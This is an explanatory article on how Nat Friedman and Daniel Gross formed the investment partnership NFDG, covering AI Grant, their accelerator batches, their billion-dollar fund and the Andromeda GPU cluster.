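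Cowen advised Pioneer informally from the start, and in 2022 he and Gross published *Talent*, a book about finding able and creative people. They argue that employers put too much weight on intelligence for most jobs, and that standard interview questions mainly test how well a candidate has prepared. They prefer to ask candidates which browser tabs they have open, because what people read in their spare time is harder to rehearse.

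Pioneer similarly favoured what people do over how they present themselves, and Gross had been judged this way as a founder. When he was raising money for Greplin, an investor pointed out that users couldn't connect two Twitter accounts, and Gross fixed this before their next meeting. He thought investors looked at what he had done in three days and imagined where that pace would take him in a year. Pioneer's weekly reports let strangers judge people's progress in the same way.

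Gross told Indie Hackers that a few months of running the contest had changed his view of the main job, from identifying talented people to motivating them. In his view, people who join an elite university or company work harder largely because they notice how good everyone else is. He also disagreed with the common advice to ignore other people's opinions, saying that founders should ignore the crowd but pay attention to the 15 to 18 people whose judgement they most respect.

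### Investing before the partnership

Gross began buying stakes in startups in 2011, while he was still running Greplin, and continued throughout these years. Y Combinator's January 2017 announcement listed six of the companies, including Cruise, a self-driving car company that General Motors bought in 2016, and Gusto, which sells payroll software. By August 2017 he also held shares in GitHub, more than a year before Friedman took charge of it.

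Later lists of his investments are more impressive. The podcast What Got You There added Coinbase and the design-software company Figma. Mercury's *Daniel Gross*, a profile for founders seeking money, added Uber, Airtable and Notion. The profile described him as a full-time angel who typically invested $1 million, in any industry except biotech. That is a very large amount for an angel, and closer to what a small venture fund would invest.

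These lists show that Gross had access to good companies, but they are a poor guide to how well he chose. They omit when he invested and at what price, and a stake in Uber bought in 2011 would have done far better than one bought in 2016. The selection also changes with the companies' results. Of the six companies Y Combinator named in 2017, only Cruise appears among Mercury's highlights. On his website, Gross describes himself as an investor in startups, "often with Nat Friedman".

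## How the partnership formed, 2017 to 2023

The first project that Friedman and Gross ran together was AI Grant, which gave $50,000 to ten AI projects in spring 2017 and took no share of anything they produced. Friedman was then at Microsoft, and Gross had joined Y Combinator a few months earlier.

### The first grants

Gross and Friedman (2017) presented the programme that July in *Show HN*, a post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers that Y Combinator runs. They called AI Grant a "non-profit, distributed AI research lab" and also described it as a side project. Anyone could apply, and the form was meant to take less than five minutes. Each winner would get $2,500 in cash, half the first round's average, along with $20,000 in Google cloud credits, 250 hours on another company's GPUs and $6,000 worth of data labelling. Winners could also ask questions of experts such as Andrej Karpathy,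 who ran AI at Tesla.

The Google credits alone were worth eight times the cash. This suited the work, because someone who trains neural networks in the evenings needs computer time more than a salary. Cloud companies give some computer time away, hoping to gain customers.

Neither man explained how they had met, either in the post or at the Stripe conference in 2026. It is also slightly unclear whose idea AI Grant was. Patel introduced Friedman alone as its founder in 2023, but AI Grant credits both men with establishing it.

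The second round drew nearly 1,000 applications, and Gross and Friedman chose 20. When they announced the winners in November, they said the applicants ranged from Google researchers to high-school students, and that the best research ideas often come from outsiders. In these early rounds, one team wanted to detect child abuse in X-rays, and one man was teaching a neural network to make puns. Aidan Gomez, who used his grant to work on code-breaking, later co-founded Cohere, which builds language models for businesses.

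Gross opened a third round in April 2018 with another *Show HN* post, under the username danicgross. He said AI Grant had by then given over $100,000 to 30 teams. That fits the earlier figures of ten grants averaging $5,000 and twenty of $2,500, which total $100,000. His headline offered $2,500 "in minutes", but applicants who had spent hours describing their projects then found they also had to complete a 10-minute personality questionnaire and a 20-minute brain-teaser.

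Several readers complained. One objected that thousands of people would give up their ideas and psychological data for a lottery ticket. Another couldn't find a clear privacy policy for the tests and asked why anyone would collect results they didn't plan to use. Gross had a good answer to the objection about ideas. He said the money was "literally a gift" and that AI Grant had no rights to what the winners made.

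Gross was less convincing about the tests. He said they were an experiment, wouldn't affect that round's decisions and could be skipped, although the form listed them as compulsory. He wanted to expand the programme and needed "better ways to identify scientists we should support". Four months later he launched Pioneer, a contest meant to solve the same problem.

AI Grant's final totals are uncertain. According to *AI Grant*, a 2022 directory entry on GPT-3 Demo, the program gave over $500,000 "in money and resources" to more than fifty teams. That sum presumably includes the cloud credits, but the number of teams is harder to explain. AI Grant later counted 36 individual winners, and its list of early grants has 30 projects, the number it had funded before the third round.

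### Investing together and separately

Friedman ran GitHub from late 2018 until November 2021, so he presumably had little time for startups. After he left, he and Gross could invest together full-time, but their joint investments are hard to separate from their individual ones.

Investor directories give only a partial record of the investments Friedman and Gross made together. Signal's *Investing Profile* of Friedman lists Gross as a fellow investor in Granola, an app that takes notes in meetings. The sums it gives, such as $20 million in August 2024, are what Granola raised from all its investors, not what the two men put in. Signal also lists both men as investors in Magic, a startup building AI for programmers, which raised $320 million that same month. Both rounds came after the 2023 fund, so they are little evidence of how the two invested during their angel years.

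Some of the older stakes began with Gross. Microsoft described him, but not Friedman, as an early investor in Stripe, Figma and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He knew Stripe early because Greplin was one of its first customers, as Patrick Collison recalled at the Stripe conference. Investing.com listed Stripe among NFDG's holdings in 2025. It may have been counting shares that Gross bought long before the firm existed, or the fund may have bought its own.

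Gross told the same audience that Friedman had been among the earliest users of Stripe, Figma and GPT, and that a good way to predict technology was to look at what Friedman was doing now and "project forward". He was partly joking, since Friedman had just spent several minutes praising eBay. But Copilot and the investments the two made together in 2022 had begun in much this way.

### From gifts to investments

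In summer 2022 they relaunched AI Grant as an accelerator. AI Grant said that AI research had become abundant in the five years since the first grants, while work on products was "just getting started". The programme offered $250,000 in cash, $250,000 in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud, early access to Stability AI's models and a week in San Francisco.

Applications closed on 1 October 2022, according to GPT-3 Demo. That date supports Collison's recollection that the call came before ChatGPT. Friedman and Gross gave Midjourney, Copilot and Jasper as examples of what they wanted, products that had grown very quickly and reached millions of users.

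The 2017 winners kept everything they made, while the 2022 winners got a hundred times as much cash but had to form a company and sell part of it through an uncapped SAFE. AI Grant's SAFE also had a "most favoured nation" clause, which lets an investor claim any better terms that the startup later gives to someone else. If a startup took AI Grant's $250,000 and then sold another investor a SAFE with a $10 million cap, AI Grant could ask for the same cap. If the next round then valued the company at $25 million, AI Grant's stake before the new money would be about 2.4% instead of 1%.

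Even with that clause, the offer was generous. Y Combinator was also investing most of its standard $500,000 on an uncapped SAFE by then, but it took 7% of each company for the first $125,000, whereas AI Grant didn't ask for a fixed share.

As in 2017, applicants needed no credentials, but Friedman and Gross now wanted people who enjoyed making things that others would use. Although Friedman had concluded from Copilot that every AI product has a fantastic demo, they called demos "a big plus". They said a demo gives a hint of whether the applicant cares about the user's experience.

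They also published a list of hunches about what to build, which Copilot clearly influenced. They advised founders to design products so that a bad answer does the user little harm, and warned that large models are slow and that slow mistakes are annoying. They suggested copilots for lawyers, salespeople and support staff, and found it odd that more people weren't trying to build them. They also suggested a search tool that would answer a question with a custom article and citations, which is close to what Perplexity went on to offer.

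The obvious worry was that a large company would copy any product that worked. Friedman and Gross accepted that large companies had the users, data and money, and would probably add simple AI features to their existing tools. But they thought such companies were bad at inventing products, particularly ones that overlapped with the responsibilities of two vice-presidents. Friedman had left Microsoft nine months earlier, and was presumably drawing on his experience there.

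AI Grant listed 26 companies in its first batch, including Perplexity, Cursor and Replicate. Cursor makes a code editor that competes with Copilot, and Replicate runs AI models for other companies. If each company in the batch received the standard $250,000, the investments totaled $6.5 million. Friedman and Gross had put $10 million into AI Grant, which invested through its own company, AI Grant LLC. These are the best-documented AI investments the two made together before the fund. Later accounts sometimes mix up the batches. For example, Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* calls the video startup Pika a batchmate of Cursor and Perplexity, but Pika isn't among the 26.

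A second round followed in summer 2023, with $350,000 in Azure credits. Cohere, which Gomez had co-founded after his grant, contributed $50,000 in credits for each winner. Karpathy appeared again, with Alexandr Wang and Patrick Collison, on what seems to be a list of advisers. Collison therefore had a second reason, besides NFDG's stake in Stripe, to speak well of the programme.

In 2023 AI Grant was again giving open-source projects cash or computer time, without asking for anything in return. One recipient maintained llama-cpp-python, which helps programmers run language models on their own computers.

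In late 2022, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, interviewed Friedman and Gross twice about the AI market. In October they talked about the spread of AI beyond a few laboratories and why software would "finally become truly deflationary", according to Stratechery's *October 2022* (2022). In December, just after ChatGPT's release, Thompson asked whether brands would matter more once anyone could generate text and images. Friedman replied that trust and surprising, true ideas would become more valuable.

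Friedman didn't think ChatGPT had original insights. He said that when he asked it how to solve a problem, it would give him about five obvious suggestions, but sometimes he hadn't tried two of them (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Ben Thompson interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, 2022). The accelerator rested on a similar judgement, that a model without original insights could still be the basis of a useful product.

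According to the Computer History Museum's *Nat Friedman*, in 2023 the pair joined the computer scientist Brent Seales in another open call, the Vesuvius Challenge, which invited people to read ancient scrolls from Herculaneum using X-ray scans. Friedman told Patel that they chose a prize over a grant to one team because there were many possible methods and a crowd could try them faster.

### The billion-dollar fund

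The $10 million in AI Grant was apparently Friedman and Gross's own money. The fund they raised in 2023 was about a hundred times as large, at $1.1 billion according to SaaStr's *The Unlikely Journey of One Of Silicon Valley’s Fastest-Growing Debut Venture Funds*. SaaStr is an investors' blog and its tone is admiring, but Signal lists a similar figure of $1 billion.

Most first funds raise well under $100 million, because outside investors want to see results before they commit more. Friedman and Gross had few joint results by 2023, when their first accelerator batch was less than a year old. Their backers must have relied mainly on what each man had done separately, and on the sudden demand for AI investments.

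By that summer, the pair were telling AI Grant applicants that they also made investments of $1 million to $100 million, usually as the lead investor, who negotiates the price of a round. A $100 million investment would have used about a tenth of the fund.

NFDG is either the same business as "C2 Investment" or very closely connected to it. Signal lists Friedman and Gross as investors at C2 Investment and files their 2024 investment in Safe Superintelligence under that name, but Safe Superintelligence named NFDG as the investor.

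NFDG has been registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, since 17 August 2020, according to FINTRX's directory entry *NFDG*. Friedman was still running GitHub then and would stay for another 15 months. FINTRX now lists both men as managing members but also describes the company as having an individual owner.

Gross may have set the company up for his own investments, and Friedman may have joined later, when it took both men's initials. Their identification numbers in the regulators' database fit this explanation, because new entrants get numbers in roughly ascending order and Friedman's is about 500,000 higher than Gross's. But Gross could have got his number through earlier work, so the explanation is only a plausible guess.

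### The Andromeda Cluster

In June 2023 Friedman and Gross announced that the startups they backed could use a cluster of about 2,500 H100s, Nvidia's best GPU at the time. They said the cluster could train a model the size of Meta's largest LLaMA, then a leading open language model, in about ten days. Meta had needed about three weeks with 2,048 previous-generation chips.

Friedman and Gross committed more than $100 million upfront to the Andromeda cluster, according to Upstarts Media, which cites *Forbes*. Estimates posted on Hacker News when the cluster launched make that figure plausible. One commenter said an H100 cost $35,000 to $40,000, which comes to $88 million to $100 million for 2,500 of them. Another cited an estimate of $4 million a month from Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and at that rate $100 million would pay for about two years. The monthly figure is probably the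 better guide, because Andromeda leased its chips from CoreWeave and other cloud companies.

The cluster was useful because startups need GPUs in bursts. Mostaque estimated that each chip cost about $1,600 a month, so a startup that wanted 1,000 of them for a month to train one model would need $1.6 million. If a cloud company insisted on a one-year contract, the bill would be $19.2 million, mostly for months when the startup wasn't using the chips. The largest cloud companies wanted multi-year contracts, and smaller ones might make a startup wait when a bigger customer appeared.

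Friedman and Gross signed the long contracts for Andromeda themselves and let the startups take turns using the chips. They charged slightly more than they paid, but a startup could still save a great deal. They also risked having to pay for idle chips if demand fell.

Capacity did run out. According to Upstarts Media, a small team called phone companies, cryptocurrency miners and computer makers such as Dell to look for spare capacity. On a Friday in November 2023, Gross offered Wil Moushey the job of running Andromeda and asked for an answer by Monday. Gross had backed Moushey's startup, which had recently closed. By early 2024 Andromeda had more than 4,000 GPUs, and its users included Pika and ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices.

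Andromeda also helped Friedman and Gross win deals. Investors' money is interchangeable, so those competing for a popular startup usually have to offer a higher price or promise advice. In 2023, a founder with two similar offers had a good reason to choose the one that included access to chips.

A Hacker News reader asked whether the cluster was "mainly" a way to get dealflow, the supply of startups that come to an investor. Someone evidently speaking for the cluster's owners more or less agreed, answering, "And to support startups we invest in who need GPUs!"

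A more serious objection is that only rich investors can compete this way. A small fund may have better judgement, but it can't commit $100 million to chips, and a startup without a rich backer still has to wait for them. Larger firms could do the same on a greater scale. Clark reported in *Andreessen Horowitz Is Building a Stash of More Than 20,000 GPUs* that the firm, one of the biggest in venture capital, planned to rent that many to its startups.

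The shortage already favoured whoever could sign the largest contract, and Andromeda's shared cluster let much smaller companies train models too. AI Grant also gave some open-source projects free time on it. But Friedman and Gross decided who could use it, so Andromeda widened access mainly for people they had chosen. Andromeda later became a separate company that sells to anyone and, according to Upstarts Media, gives NFDG's startups no preference.

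### When NFDG began

NFDG has at least five possible starting dates. In 2017 Friedman and Gross began working together on AI Grant, which was not yet an investment business because it took no ownership in the projects it funded. The SEC registration dates from 2020, though it may have covered only Gross at first. Friedman left GitHub in 2021, which made a firm possible by freeing him to invest full-time but did not itself establish one.

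NeuronFeed's directory entry, *Nat Friedman & Daniel Gross*, gives 2022 as the founding year. NeuronFeed is a weak source by itself, but Collison's account is similar. At the Stripe conference, he said that the two had "started an investment firm together" and then immediately described the call for AI products that summer. SaaStr dates the firm to 2023, when it raised its fund.

NFDG's founding date depends on whether the name refers to the partnership between Friedman and Gross or to their venture fund. The partnership is better dated to 2022. By the end of that year, they had put their own money into a joint company and invited startups to apply to it, and they were in effect already investing as partners. The venture fund, which has outside investors, began in 2023.
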